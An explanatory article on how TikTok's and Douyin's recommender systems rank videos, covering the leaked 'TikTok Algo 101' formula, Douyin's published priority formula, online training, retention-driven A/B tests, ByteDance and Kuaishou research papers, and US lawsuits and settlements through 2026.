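# TikTok's recommendation objective and real-time online training

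## What TikTok's feed is and how recommender systems work

TikTok is an app for short videos. Its main screen, the For You feed, is an endless sequence of videos that a recommender system chooses separately for each user. A recommender system is software that uses records of past behaviour to estimate how a person will react to each of many items, and shows the items with the best estimates. Users can follow accounts and search for topics, but the feed depends on neither. A new user who follows nobody still gets a full feed, and it starts to change after a few swipes.

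TikTok's For You feed shows one full-screen video at a time. Each video plays automatically, and a swipe brings up the next. For every video, the app records how many seconds passed before the swipe, along with any like, comment, share, follow or replay. This data is unusually clean compared with data from a page of thumbnails, where most items go unclicked and nobody can tell whether the person disliked them or never looked. A user who never presses a button can still generate hundreds of these records in an evening.

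### ByteDance, Douyin and the American service

Zhang Yiming founded ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok, in 2012. Its first large product, Toutiao, was a news app that chose articles by readers' predicted interest. The company launched Douyin in China in 2016 and TikTok for users elsewhere in 2017. The two apps look alike and share an origin, and journalists often describe Douyin as the Chinese version of TikTok, as etailment's German trade report *TikTok Shop* (2026) does. But the apps have separate accounts, videos and regulators, and their similar appearance doesn't prove that they use identical models, so a finding about one is at best a clue about the other.

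ByteDance runs Douyin in mainland China and TikTok in most of the rest of the world, including the European Union, where the app has more than 189 million monthly users according to e15's *Ovládnout čínský TikTok láká i Evropu. Zájem má mediální magnát blízký Trumpovi*. TikTok USDS Joint Venture has provided the US service since 22 January 2026, according to its own filing in California. A 2024 law had required ByteDance to sell the US business or see the app banned. Silver Lake, Oracle and MGX now each hold 15% of the joint venture, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%.

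The founding announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, includes a promise to "retrain, test, and update the content recommendation algorithm on U.S. user data" and to keep that algorithm in Oracle's US cloud. Fortune (2026) reported that ByteDance licenses the existing algorithm to the venture under the deal. Advertising and e-commerce stay with the US entities of TikTok's global business.

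What has happened since is harder to establish. On 29 May 2026 Senator Edward Markey (2026) wrote to the venture's chief executive, complaining that after four months it had provided neither a timetable nor a status report. He asked whether the retraining would cover the entire core recommender or only portions of it, and whether "user data" meant profile metadata alone or behaviour as well. The last question matters because TikTok's feed depends on learning from behaviour. The venture had also promised to review the source code. Markey cited an estimate that the code runs to two billion lines, and an earlier court declaration in which a Justice Department official said Oracle had estimated that a review would take three years.

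In a July legal opinion on whether federal employees may use TikTok on government devices, the Justice Department (2026) was more definite, writing that the venture "has revised" the recommendation algorithm and cybersecurity program that ByteDance originally developed. Revising is vaguer than retraining on American data, and the department's lawyers said the purpose was to protect federal government information, which is different from changing what the feed recommends. In November Leerssen (2026) wrote in *Should Europe Replicate the US TikTok Deal?* that the venture still depended on ByteDance's licence and that key details remained undisclosed. The promise to retrain is on record, but how much of the system the venture has retrained, and when, remains unclear. Studies of American users from before 2026 describe the feed that ByteDance ran.

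### From upload to screen

The stock of videos is enormous and turns over constantly. According to company figures in The Korea Times' *Inside TikTok's transparency center* (2026), TikTok removed more than 254,000 videos in Korea in the first quarter of 2026, equal to 0.3% of local uploads. That implies something like 85 million uploads in one country in three months, or nearly a million a day. (The percentage is a rounded one, so the true number could lie anywhere from about 70 to 100 million.)

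Automated scanners check an upload's images, sound and text before it can reach the feed, but they do not catch everything in time. In Korea, 57.4% of the videos TikTok removed had no views yet. The rest had already been seen, though mostly by few people.

If ten million videos are eligible for a user and a good predictive model needs a tenth of a millisecond to score each one, scoring them all would take about seventeen minutes of computing. The app has a fraction of a second. Large recommenders therefore work in stages, starting with faster, less accurate ones. The figures that follow are typical of big video services, not TikTok's own.

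Retrieval cuts millions of videos to a few thousand candidates, using several simple methods in parallel. One looks for videos similar to those the user recently finished, another for videos popular in the user's country, and another for new uploads that don't have an audience yet. The only aim at this stage is to avoid discarding good videos.

The ranking stage uses the model that needs more compute. For each candidate, it predicts several things, such as the chance of a like, the chance of a comment and the expected seconds of viewing. A formula then combines these predictions into a ranking score. A leaked internal document gives a simplified version of TikTok's formula. At a tenth of a millisecond each, three thousand candidates take 0.3 seconds to score, or less when many machines share the work.

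A final pass adjusts the order for variety. The ten highest-scoring videos may all show the same football goal, and a user who would enjoy any one of them will not enjoy watching all ten. TikTok calls its measures against such runs of similar videos "dispersion". The app then shows the videos and logs the user's reaction to each one, and those logs become training data for the next round.

The logs hold reactions only to videos that the system displayed, and more data alone doesn't fill that gap. If the model wrongly estimates that a user has no interest in chess, it shows no chess videos, so there are no reactions to correct the estimate. Partly for this reason, engineers reserve some places in the feed for videos whose appeal to the user is less certain.

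### Embeddings, sparse parameters and dense parameters

A recommender model represents each user and video with an embedding, a list of learned numbers, because it cannot calculate with labels such as "user 48213" and "video 7719". Real embeddings have dozens or hundreds of entries, but a simplified example can use two. A user's embedding might be (0.9, 0.1), a cooking clip's (0.8, 0.0) and a football clip's (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying the user's numbers by each clip's, entry by entry, and adding the products gives 0.72 for cooking and 0.18 for football, so the cooking clip ranks first. A standard function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns the 0.72 into a probability of about 0.67 that the user will finish the cooking clip.

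If the user swipes the clip away, the outcome is 0. The prediction was 0.67, so the error is −0.67. Training adds to the user's embedding the product of this error, the video's embedding and a small step size. With a step size of 0.1, the user's embedding moves from (0.9, 0.1) to about (0.85, 0.1), and the predicted probability falls from 0.67 to 0.66. Training adjusts the video's embedding in a similar way. Any meaning an entry has, such as the first one standing for cooking, emerges from a very large number of these small corrections rather than from anyone's decision.

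Engineers call the embeddings sparse parameters because each view uses only a few of them, those for the user, the video, and perhaps the sound and the creator. Dense parameters are the weights of the neural network that computes predictions from the embeddings and from facts such as language and time of day. Every view uses all of these weights. A billion users with 64 numbers each make 64 billion sparse parameters, even without counting videos, while the shared network may have tens of millions of dense ones.

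The dense weights and the embeddings also need updating at different rates. The dense weights hold most of the general patterns, such as long videos tending to lose viewers, and these change slowly. The embedding of a video posted this morning contains nothing useful until people have watched the video and the model has trained on what they did.

### Batch training, online training and AUC

In batch training, engineers collect logs over a period such as a day, train a model on them, and use it to replace the one serving users. The new model's parameters then stay fixed until the next replacement. If a clip appears at nine in the morning and millions of people are watching it by noon, a model trained overnight still scores it with the default values it assigns to unknown videos.

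In online training, a model keeps learning from live data while it is in use. A training copy of the model adjusts its parameters as a stream of user reactions arrives, and the system periodically transfers the new values to the copy that serves users. The time between transfers is called the synchronisation interval, and Monolith, ByteDance's published system for online training, shortens it to minutes. Engineers have less control over this process than over training on a stored batch, where they can shuffle the examples, go over them several times and test the result before release. The model usually gets each example from a live stream only once, in the order in which it happens, and an hour of corrupted data can reach users before anyone has looked at it.

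Online training updates a model's parameters, which changes how the model turns inputs into predictions for every user who shares those parameters. A feed can also adapt without online training. The model's inputs can include the last twenty videos the user watched, and those inputs change with every swipe even if the parameters have not been updated for a week. A feed that shows more dogs after a user watches two dog videos is therefore not proof of online training.

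To find out whether fresher parameters help, engineers need a measure of prediction quality, and the usual one is AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Take four videos. A user finished A and C and skipped B and D, and the model had given them these chances of being finished:

| Video | Predicted chance | What the user did |
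|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | finished |
| B | 0.7 | skipped |
| C | 0.6 | finished |
| D | 0.2 | skipped |

Pairing each finished video (A and C) with each skipped one (B and D) gives four pairs. The model correctly ranks A above both B and D, and C above D, but it wrongly ranks C below B. Three of the four pairs are right, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

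AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving all four leaves it at 0.75, even though the model now badly underestimates how often this user finishes videos. That can matter in a feed whose ranking score adds up several predictions, because halving one of them changes its share of the total.

### Three objectives, and how far ahead they look

The common claim that TikTok's algorithm optimizes for watch time covers three separate objectives, each of which can change independently.

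Training aims to make the model's predictions accurate. For a yes-or-no reaction, the usual penalty is the log loss, which is −log(p) if the reaction occurs and −log(1 − p) if it does not, where p is the predicted chance. If the model predicts a 90% chance of a like, the penalty is 0.11 if the user likes the video and 2.30 if they don't. The penalty does not favour likes over skips, so a model does just as well by correctly predicting that a user will hate a video as by correctly predicting that they will love it.

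The ranking score determines how the system uses the model's predictions. Suppose a comment is worth 10 points and finishing the video is worth 1, each multiplied by its predicted probability. A provocative clip with a 10% chance of a comment and a 40% chance of being finished scores 1.4. A pleasant clip with a 2% chance of a comment and a 90% chance of being finished scores 1.1. If a comment is worth only 5 points, the same predictions give scores of 0.9 and 1.0, and the pleasant clip ranks higher.

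The company judges the product as a whole by metrics such as time spent and retention, meaning whether users come back after a given number of days. Companies usually apply these metrics through A/B tests, in which a random group of users gets a changed version and managers keep the change if the group's numbers improve. Even if the ranking model doesn't estimate retention, months of such tests will favour the weights that raise it.

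This separation also limits what the American retraining can achieve. New training data change the predictions, but unless the joint venture also changes the weights and the company metrics, even a fully retrained system would optimize for the same goals as before.

The objectives also differ in how far into the future they extend. A myopic recommender picks the video with the best expected next reaction. A planning system maximises a sum over time, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the r terms are successive rewards and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. If one clip holds a user for 30 seconds with no further effect, and another holds them for 20 seconds but adds an expected 40 seconds of viewing tomorrow, the myopic system picks the first. With γ at 0.9, the planning system picks the second, because it values that clip at 20 + 0.9 × 40 = 56, compared with 30 for the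 first.

A myopic system can also steer people, because its choices have later effects whether or not it calculates them. People watch what the feed offers, which shifts some of their tastes, the logs record the shifted tastes, and the next version of the model trains on those logs. This loop takes about a day with batch training and minutes with online training. Such a system could be an effective optimizer, moving a measured outcome a long way in practice without planning to.

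Faster learning can make a short-sighted system steer people more strongly only if two things are true. Parameters that are minutes old must predict reactions better than parameters that are a day old, and better prediction of the next reaction must change what people later do, not just help the system keep up with what they already like.

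## The leaked ranking formula

TikTok's way of combining predictions into a ranking score became public in December 2021, when Ben Smith of the New York Times reported on an internal document, "TikTok Algo 101". Engineers in Beijing had written it to explain the recommender to nontechnical colleagues. According to *What Makes TikTok Tick*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Smith got the document from an employee who worried that TikTok was distributing videos that could encourage self-harm. TikTok confirmed that the document was genuine.

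The Times did not publish the document itself, and Gizmodo looked for a copy without finding one. The public evidence is therefore what Smith quoted and paraphrased, plus the comments of people he consulted. One of them was Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, who found it short on detail about how TikTok makes its predictions, according to the extract in FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021). It does contain an equation for using them:

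Plike × Vlike + Pcomment × Vcomment + Eplaytime × Vplaytime + Pplay × Vplay

The system calculates this score for each candidate video and shows the user the highest-scoring ones. The engineers warned that the equation was "highly simplified" and that the real one was much more complicated but followed the same logic.

### What the letters probably mean

The Times report did not define the terms. P probably stands for a predicted probability, E for an expected amount and V for the value the company puts on the reaction. *What Makes TikTok Tick* also interprets them this way. A like either happens or doesn't, so the model estimates its probability, while for play time it estimates a number of seconds.

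On this reading, the formula's four terms add up to an expected value, the average number of points from showing this video to this person. The addition is valid even though people who comment on a video often also like it, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. However, the formula cannot give a combination of actions its own value. A comment adds the same Vcomment whether the person watched the whole video or two seconds of it, and whether the comment is delighted or furious.

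Gizmodo instead interpreted the terms as the video's length and the number of likes and comments it already has. That reading doesn't fit the letters in the formula well. It also conflicts with the document's description of scores that depend on the user, since a video's like count is the same for everyone. Douyin has since published its own formula, which multiplies predicted probabilities by values, making the first reading much more likely.

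The last term is still puzzling because videos in the For You feed start automatically. Nearly every video that appears also plays, so the probability of a play would always be close to 1 and of little use for ranking. "Play" may mean that the user watches for some minimum number of seconds, or the term may matter mainly on screens where users tap a thumbnail to start a video. The example below assumes a minimum viewing time.

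### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Video A is a short joke that people tend to like, and video B is a longer story that people tend to keep watching.

| | Video A | Video B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.05 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Chance of a comment | 0.005 | 0.002 | 30 |
| Expected play time | 12 seconds | 25 seconds | 0.1 per second |
| Chance of a play | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

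Video A scores 0.50 + 0.15 + 1.20 + 0.45 = 2.30. Video B scores 0.20 + 0.06 + 2.50 + 0.40 = 3.16, so the app shows B first. The user is more likely to like, comment on and play A, but B's thirteen extra seconds outweigh those three advantages.

Suppose the company raises the weight of a like from 10 to 50 and changes nothing else. Video A then scores 4.30 and video B 3.96, so A ranks first. The order flips at a like weight of about 39. Only the ratios between the weights affect the ranking, since doubling all four weights would double both scores. A like counts as much as 100 seconds of viewing when its weight is 10, and as much as 500 seconds when its weight is 50.

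The model's predictions about the user, and their accuracy, were the same both times. Training supplies the P and E terms, and records of behaviour can correct them because they show, for example, whether the user liked the video. These records can't show whether a like should be worth 100 seconds or 500. The company has to choose that value, either directly or by running A/B tests against its own metrics.

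Choosing which terms to include is a decision of the same kind, because leaving a reaction out is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. The published equation has no term for whether the user was glad an hour later to have watched the video, although the longer equation TikTok actually uses could include one.

In practice, an error in the predictions can have the same effect as a change in the weights. Suppose the model overestimates every chance of a like fourfold. With the original weights, video A then scores 3.80 and video B 3.76, and the order flips just as it did when the company changed the weight on likes. The AUC for likes would not reveal the error, because it depends only on the order of the predictions.

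Creators also react to the weights. Begging for likes can raise the chance of a like without making the video better. To counter this, the document includes a penalty for videos that explicitly ask viewers to like them. It also includes adjustments for boredom and the company's growth goals.

### Douyin's published version

Douyin gave its own account in 2025. TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025) reports that the company announced ten measures in January to make its platform more transparent, and that its president, Han Shangyou, announced a website called the Safety and Trust Center on 30 March. Both announcements came under regulatory scrutiny, as the government had begun a three-month campaign against filter bubbles and discriminatory pricing in November 2024. Some English coverage confused the two apps. TechNode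 called Douyin TikTok's parent, and the headline of EqualOcean's *TikTok Reveals Algorithm Principles for the First Time* (2025) attributed Douyin's site to TikTok.

The site has what Douyin calls a recommendation priority formula. Pandaily's *Douyin's Algorithm Transparency Drive* (2025) translates it as the predicted probability of a user action multiplied by the value weight of that action, which gives the video's priority score. This is one P × V term of the leaked equation, and the system combines such terms across many actions. The document leaked from TikTok and the one published by its sister app more than three years later therefore describe the same design. This is good evidence about the form of the calculation, but no evidence that the weights are similar.

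Douyin's list of actions is much longer than the four in the leak. It includes following the creator, saving or sharing a video, opening the comments, and watching to the end or only partway. Some actions come later, such as going back to a saved video or searching for related material. Cognitive Technology Team's *Understanding Douyin's Recommendation Algorithm*, a digest of an article on Douyin's site, also lists tapping the creator's picture and time spent in the comments.

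Values can also be negative, which the leaked equation doesn't show. In the worked example, suppose the chance that the user marks the video as unwanted is 0.1% for A and 0.6% for B, and that this reaction is worth minus 200 points. With the original weights for everything else, A falls from 2.30 to 2.10 and B from 3.16 to 1.96, so even a rare reaction can change which video ranks first if its weight is large enough.

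Douyin's objective has also changed over time. When most clips ran for 15 seconds, the system mainly optimized for completion, meaning whether the user watched to the end. This became a poor measure as videos got longer, because fewer viewers finish a good three-minute explanation than a 15-second joke, and completion alone would rank the explanation too low. Douyin responded by predicting several reactions and weighing them against each other, which it calls multi-objective modelling.

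It is unclear what "value" means in the formula. Pandaily describes it as the value the user would gain from watching. Cognitive Technology Team's digest describes a broader measure that includes creators' earnings and the health of the platform, and is meant to benefit users, creators and Douyin together. If the digest is right, a video can rank higher for reasons unrelated to what the user gets from it. Neither account gives the weight of each factor.

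Both accounts mention "minute-level" updates, but neither specifies whether new feedback changes the model's inputs, its parameters or the value weights. Pandaily says recommendations can adjust within minutes of new feedback. The digest puts the claim under a heading about the value weights, but the text below it is about how soon a user's action takes effect.

### Who decides what becomes popular

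Douyin uses its formula to argue that users, rather than the platform, decide who becomes famous. A passage from its Safety and Trust Center, reposted by the Chinese site Ganhuoku, compares the process to a mass audition. Douyin says the algorithm can only estimate likes, shares and similar reactions, and that the content causes those reactions.

This is half right. A creator can succeed without being selected by anyone at Douyin, and a video that bores everyone will score badly under most sets of weights. But the company decides how much each kind of user reaction counts. In the worked example, the same user, with the same likely reactions, gets video A under one set of weights and video B under another.

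Feng's *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure* quotes the site's description of the algorithm as a mathematical process that finds correlations between behaviour and features of the content "rather than understanding the content itself". The formula fits this description in that it has no term for whether a video is true or harmful, so the constraints on content come mostly from outside the score. Han acknowledged that this causes safety problems, which Douyin tries to solve by having machines and human reviewers filter out bad videos at several stages.

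### The interactive demonstration

Around the beginning of March 2026, Douyin added an animated demonstration to the site. Visitors can follow a video from retrieval to ranking and adjust some of the settings (心月, 2026, *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序 平台首次发布可交互的算法科普演示*).

Retrieval uses a two-tower model. One neural network turns facts about the user into an embedding, a second does the same for each video, and the model measures how closely the two embeddings match. Because the video network needs no information about the user, the system can compute the videos' embeddings in advance and only has to look for close matches when somebody opens the app. This saves a great deal of computing but reduces accuracy, because the model combines information about the user and the video only in the final comparison.

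For ranking, the demonstration uses Wide & Deep, a design Google popularised. The wide part is a single layer that memorises which features have occurred together in past data, for example that people who finish one creator's videos finish the next one too. The deep part is a network of several layers that generalises to combinations that were rare or absent in that data. The model adds the two results and converts the sum into a probability. If the wide part contributes 0.4 and the deep part 0.8, the function from the embedding example turns 1.2 into a probability of 0.77. For a new creator with no history, the wide part might contribute nothing, and the deep part's 0.8 alone would give 0.69.

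Visitors can also turn the hand of an "interest clock", which shifts the recommendations according to the time of day. Another control, a slider for random perturbation, makes the list more varied, which Douyin presents as a way out of filter bubbles. A simple way to get this effect is to add a random number to each ranking score. With the original scores of 3.16 and 2.30, random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 would put video A first about 1% of the time. Between −1 and 1, it would come first about 16% of the time. Visitors can adjust the slider only on the demonstration page, and 心月 gives no setting for the real feed.

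### Ordinary engineering, and why it still worried people

McAuley called the description in the leaked document "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff". He thought TikTok's advantage came from enormous amounts of data and highly engaged users who are happy to let an algorithm choose for them. TechRadar's *TikTok secret algorithm is a big 'Duh!'* called the logic "insanely obvious". Smith saw nothing inherently sinister in it.

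Later work supports McAuley on the engineering. *Co-optimize Content Generation and Consumption in a Large Scale Video Recommendation System* (2024), a conference abstract, describes prediction models combined with value models as the "de-facto standard" for ranking on large platforms. It adds that companies typically build these systems around passive consumption and rank content to increase it.

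That aim worried the critics. Joshua Tucker, who co-directs New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, told Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok's seemingly all-knowing algorithm* that companies like TikTok "want to have eyeballs on the page", though he also admired the interface. The data scientist Guillaume Chaslot warned that the algorithm can find the content a person is vulnerable to, which will keep them watching even though it isn't what they enjoy most. He was speaking to the Wall Street Journal earlier in 2021, after looking at its experiment with automated accounts, so he was judging the feed's behaviour, not the leaked formula.

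McAuley and Chaslot can both be right. The formula is ordinary, but an ordinary formula that weights viewing time heavily will favour whatever holds attention, including videos the viewer would rather not have seen. How often that happens depends on the weights, the available videos and how people respond, so even someone with the complete formula would have to observe the system running to find out. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* treats rabbit holes and similar effects as products of the interaction between users and algorithms, and argues that researchers are far from being able to observe those feedback loops in full.

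### What remains unknown

The largest gap is that none of these descriptions of TikTok's document or Douyin's site gives a number for any of the weights. The Journal's reporters inferred from their automated accounts that time spent watching, repeat viewings and pauses counted most, but weights are hard to recover from outside. Watch time may have a large V of its own, or it may simply be the best evidence for predicting everything else, including likes, and an observer who sees only the resulting videos cannot easily tell which.

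The current terms are also uncertain. The leaked equation was a simplification when Smith described it in 2021, and Douyin's move away from completion rates shows how much an objective can change. More recently, Андрійко, in *Понад 25 моделей ШІ стежать за користувачами TikTok*, reports that an independent developer called Ayo O took the TikTok app's code apart and counted more than 25 models that run on the phone. The developer says they predict whether the user will skip a video, finish it, like it or comment on it, using signals such as battery level and the phone's movement. Those reactions overlap heavily with the terms of the leaked formula, but this is weak evidence. Code in an app may be inactive or run only for some users, and Андрійко cautions that the analysis does not confirm that TikTok uses all of these mechanisms on everyone.

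How much the system differs from place to place is also unclear. The leaked document suggests that Douyin uses a similar recommender, and the two published formulas match. But the company could use the same formula everywhere with different weights for different countries or for younger users. In the United States, the joint venture operating under ByteDance's licence has not disclosed the weights it inherited or whether it has changed them.

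## How retention and time spent shape the ranking

Besides the ranking formula, the leaked "TikTok Algo 101" document contains a flowchart of company goals. The top goal is daily active users, the number of people who use the app on a given day. According to *What Makes TikTok Tick*, the two main factors beneath it are time spent in the app and retention. Interactions such as likes and comments are further down, along with video quality, which TikTok judges by how often creators upload and whether they can earn money.

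Inverse's *TikTok internal docs reveal just how simple it is* quotes Smith's description of time spent and retention as "two closely related metrics" that the company chose to optimize to pursue its "ultimate goal". That goal is more daily active users, and retention raises their number directly. If 1,000 people each use the app on 18 days out of 30, it has 600 users on an average day. Raising the 18 to 18.6 brings the average to 620, the same gain as recruiting about 33 new people who each use the app on 18 days. A person's second hour in one evening increases the count only if it makes that person more likely to come back.

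Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, also lists four main goals for the algorithm: "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value". "Long-term user value" could mean what a person gains from the app over the years or what that person is worth to the company. The second reading fits the flowchart better, since retention and time spent both rise when someone uses the app more than they would like.

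### Weights chosen by experiment

Engineers can use A/B tests to connect the ranking score, which is for one video and one viewer, to retention, which is measured across many people over weeks. To do this, they try new weights for a month and judge them by the average number of days people use the app.

In the earlier worked example, raising the weight of a like from 10 to 50 put a short joke ahead of a longer story. Suppose the group with the higher weight watches slightly less but uses the app on 18.01 days a month instead of 18.00. A manager who wants daily active users will keep the higher weight, and the joke will then outrank the story for every viewer with the same predicted reactions. The system never estimates whether the joke will bring any of them back. Its score still covers only immediate reactions, and retention affects the ranking because people choose the weights by their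 effect over a month.

An effect that appears after a test ends can't influence the choice based on that test. Average active days can also rise because people are trying to cut down and failing.

Such tests also need very large groups. If users' monthly totals vary with a standard deviation of ten days, a simple test needs roughly 16 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.01 days (about 0.05%) at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting half that gain takes four times as many people, though analysts can reduce the required group size by adjusting for each person's earlier habits. Likes and viewing time arrive within seconds and in much greater quantity, so they are far more practical for scoring individual videos.

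The published accounts do not describe how ByteDance set any particular weight, but there is evidence that TikTok and Douyin share a procedure for releasing changes. Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times* notes that the leaked document referred TikTok employees to a "Launch Process for Douyin Recommendation Strategy", with a link to a document shared by both apps. The same article quotes Protocol's Zeyi Yang, who found that a Chinese guide with the identical formula had been circulating since January 2021, eleven months before Smith's report. The guide hides the name of its app, but its list of competitors that use recommendation algorithms includes Toutiao, Kuaishou and Weibo and omits Douyin, the most obvious one.

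### Predicting a return

A company can also add a later action, such as a return to the app, to the score as another predicted reaction with its own weight. But a return provides little evidence about any single video. Someone who opens TikTok every day may have a 95% chance of returning tomorrow whatever comes next in the feed. If every candidate video gets the same 0.95, the new term raises all the scores equally and doesn't change their order. And when a person watches 200 videos in an evening and comes back the next day, the company can't tell from the log which videos led to the return.

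Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images, avoids this problem by predicting returns to a particular item. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a model that its engineers trained to predict whether people would see or click on saved images again, on the same day or within seven days. They tested it from late April to late June 2025, with about 12 million users in each group. Clicks on revisited images rose by between 0.95% and 1.42%, depending on the measure, and the number of active users rose by 0.08%.

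Douyin's published list of actions includes going back to a saved video, so its formula could include the same kind of target. That prediction would cover behavior after the next swipe, but the formula would still score each video separately. It does not work out which sequence of videos would bring the person back most often.

### Boredom and forced recommendation

A viewer who loves one football clip may close the app after the tenth. The leaked document suggests a penalty for videos in categories the user has already watched that day. In the worked example, the longer story scores 3.16 and the joke scores 2.30. If the user has already seen two stories that day, and each lowers the next story's score by half a point, the longer story falls to 2.16 and the joke ranks first. The rule uses only the day's viewing history, but the engineers chose it because they expected bored users to close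 the app.

The document also proposes a boost for creators whose videos the user has watched before, so repetition can raise or lower a video's ranking. The net effect for a familiar creator in a familiar category depends on the weights.

Another remedy in the document, "forced recommendation," works outside the formula. The phrase suggests that the system puts a video in the feed regardless of its score, which would also help fill the gap in the logs described earlier.

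### Recovering old interests

*Trinity* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a paper by ByteDance engineers, describes a more elaborate way to keep people's longer-term interests in the feed. It addresses a problem the engineers call "interest amnesia". Douyin's ranking models train continuously on new reactions, so they fit recent and popular topics best. If a user sees no videos on economics for a while, the model gradually stops recommending them, even though the user would still watch them. The engineers blame online training for this, but they did not test a batch-trained system for comparison.

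Trinity works at the retrieval stage. It takes up to 2,500 videos that the user finished, interacted with or watched for at least ten seconds, sorts them into 128 broad and 1,024 narrow learned clusters, and counts the videos in each. In the paper's example, a user has 50 videos in one cluster, 20 in each of two others, and 4 and 2 in two more. Douyin already serves the cluster with 50 well, but it could easily neglect the two with 20, so a component called Trinity-M looks for candidates in those two. Trinity-M normally takes only one narrow cluster from each broad one, so that a user's largest interest cannot crowd out the rest.

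Trinity-LT does something similar for niche topics, and Trinity-L searches for videos resembling ones the user enjoyed longer ago. All three use the user's long history and can produce between 10,000 and 100,000 candidates. A second model then predicts how long the user will watch each candidate and uses that prediction to select about 1,000 for the main ranking stage. It treats anything watched for less than two seconds as a failure and gives no extra credit for watch time beyond five minutes.

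Yan and colleagues equate a better user experience with more daily active users, the same quantity that tops TikTok's flowchart. Because they can hardly observe that number in an A/B test, they count each person's active days instead, and also active hours, since many people open Douyin almost every day and have few days left to add. These are the changes when they added each component to Douyin, with results for MIND, an older method that represents each user with several embeddings:

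| Addition | Watch time | Active days | Active hours | Variety of tags watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | +0.093% | +0.009% | +0.033% | −0.472% |
| Trinity-M | +0.118% | +0.008% | +0.046% | +0.153% |
| Trinity-LT | +0.069% | not significant | +0.019% | +0.546% |
| Trinity-L | +0.051% | +0.009% | +0.020% | −0.080% |

The gains in active days are tiny. For people who use the app 18 days a month, a 0.008% gain amounts to one extra active day a month for every 700 people. The paper gives no group sizes or confidence intervals, so it is hard to judge how precise these figures are.

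The last column complicates the paper's case for variety. MIND raised active days about as much as Trinity-M did while narrowing what people watched, and Trinity-LT broadened their viewing the most but did not significantly change active days. On these results, a company that selected only for retention would have no reason to prefer the more varied feed. MIND was ruled out because it far exceeded the engineers' computing budget.

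### Other published tests

Later work on Douyin also reports retention. *Make It Long, Keep It Fast* (2025) describes a model that reads up to 10,000 items of a user's history, which engineers tested for a month on Douyin and its slimmed-down version, Douyin Lite. Activity over 30 days rose "modestly yet consistently", and time in the app also rose. The largest gains came from people who had been less active. The engineers accepted an estimated 17% increase in computing cost for these gains. *MSN* (2026) reports that a new model in Douyin's search function raised active days by 0.0503% and watch time by 0.2958%. Search users, unlike feed users, have already said what they want, but the company judges both features by whether people come back.

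Kuaishou, Douyin's Chinese rival, has gone further towards planning. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that optimizes the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. In a late 2024 test on a fifth of the users of Kuaishou's short-video feed, watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The paper calls even a 0.02% gain highly significant because it reflects millions of additional active users. That user count is hard to reconcile with the percentage, since 0.02% of a billion people is 200,000.

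In another Kuaishou experiment, retention and variety rose together. *ConAlign* (2026) changed the training to recover interests that biased data had suppressed. Daily active users rose by 0.069% (confidence interval 0.01% to 0.13%), and viewing time did not fall. Together with the Trinity results, this suggests that a broader feed can bring people back more often, but that retention alone doesn't guarantee a broader feed.

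### Internal documents in the state lawsuits

In October 2024, a group of US states sued TikTok after a more than two-year investigation by 14 attorneys general. NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reviewed internal material that Kentucky had redacted from its public filing. NPR's report, carried by MPR News as *Inside the TikTok documents*, describes a 2021 presentation in which TikTok saw itself in an "arms race for attention". In another presentation, TikTok estimated that 95% of smartphone users under 17 opened the app at least once a month, and an employee concluded that it had "hit a ceiling among young users". With few teenagers left to recruit, further growth in that group would have to come from more frequent use.

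The documents also describe a tool that prompts teenagers after 60 minutes of use in a day. In TikTok's tests, it cut average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, and the complaint alleges that the company did not revisit the issue. A project manager described the aim as "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", adding, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent."

A reduction of a minute and a half gives teenagers very little protection, but a 1.4% fall is a large experimental result, about twelve times the gain in watch time that Trinity-M achieved on Douyin. The comparison is rough because the two tests involved different apps and different people, but a team that values gains of a tenth of a percent would notice a 1.4% loss. The manager's remark is consistent with a company that wants to preserve time spent. The weak result alone does not show that intention,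 since people can ignore even a sincerely designed reminder. The European Commission's case against TikTok also deals with screen-time tools.

Kentucky's investigators sometimes went beyond the documents. TikTok had calculated that a habit forms after 260 videos, and the state claimed from this that an average user is likely to become addicted in under 35 minutes. In doing so, the state equated a habit with an addiction and assumed an average of about eight seconds per video. Kentucky also alleges that TikTok changed its algorithm to reduce how often the feed showed people the company considered unattractive. If so, TikTok was adjusting the feed to its own idea of good content as well as to predicted reactions.

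Lawyers suing TikTok selected all of this material, and the full documents might give a different impression. TikTok's spokesman Alex Haurek said the published material "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He also criticised NPR for reporting information that a court had since sealed.

### Settlements in 2026

TikTok has since paid to end two government cases. In August 2026, it agreed to a $400 million settlement with the Justice Department (Ortutay, 2026, *TikTok reaches $400 million settlement with US Justice Department over children's privacy*). That case concerned the collection of data from children under 13, not the design of the feed.

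Under its 25 September settlement with Alabama, TikTok must limit teenagers in the state to two hours a day, block use between midnight and 6 a.m., and prompt them to pause after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use, according to CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns*. Average daily use in TikTok's test of its reminder was less than two hours, so if Alabama's teenagers are similar, a typical day's viewing would fall within the limit.

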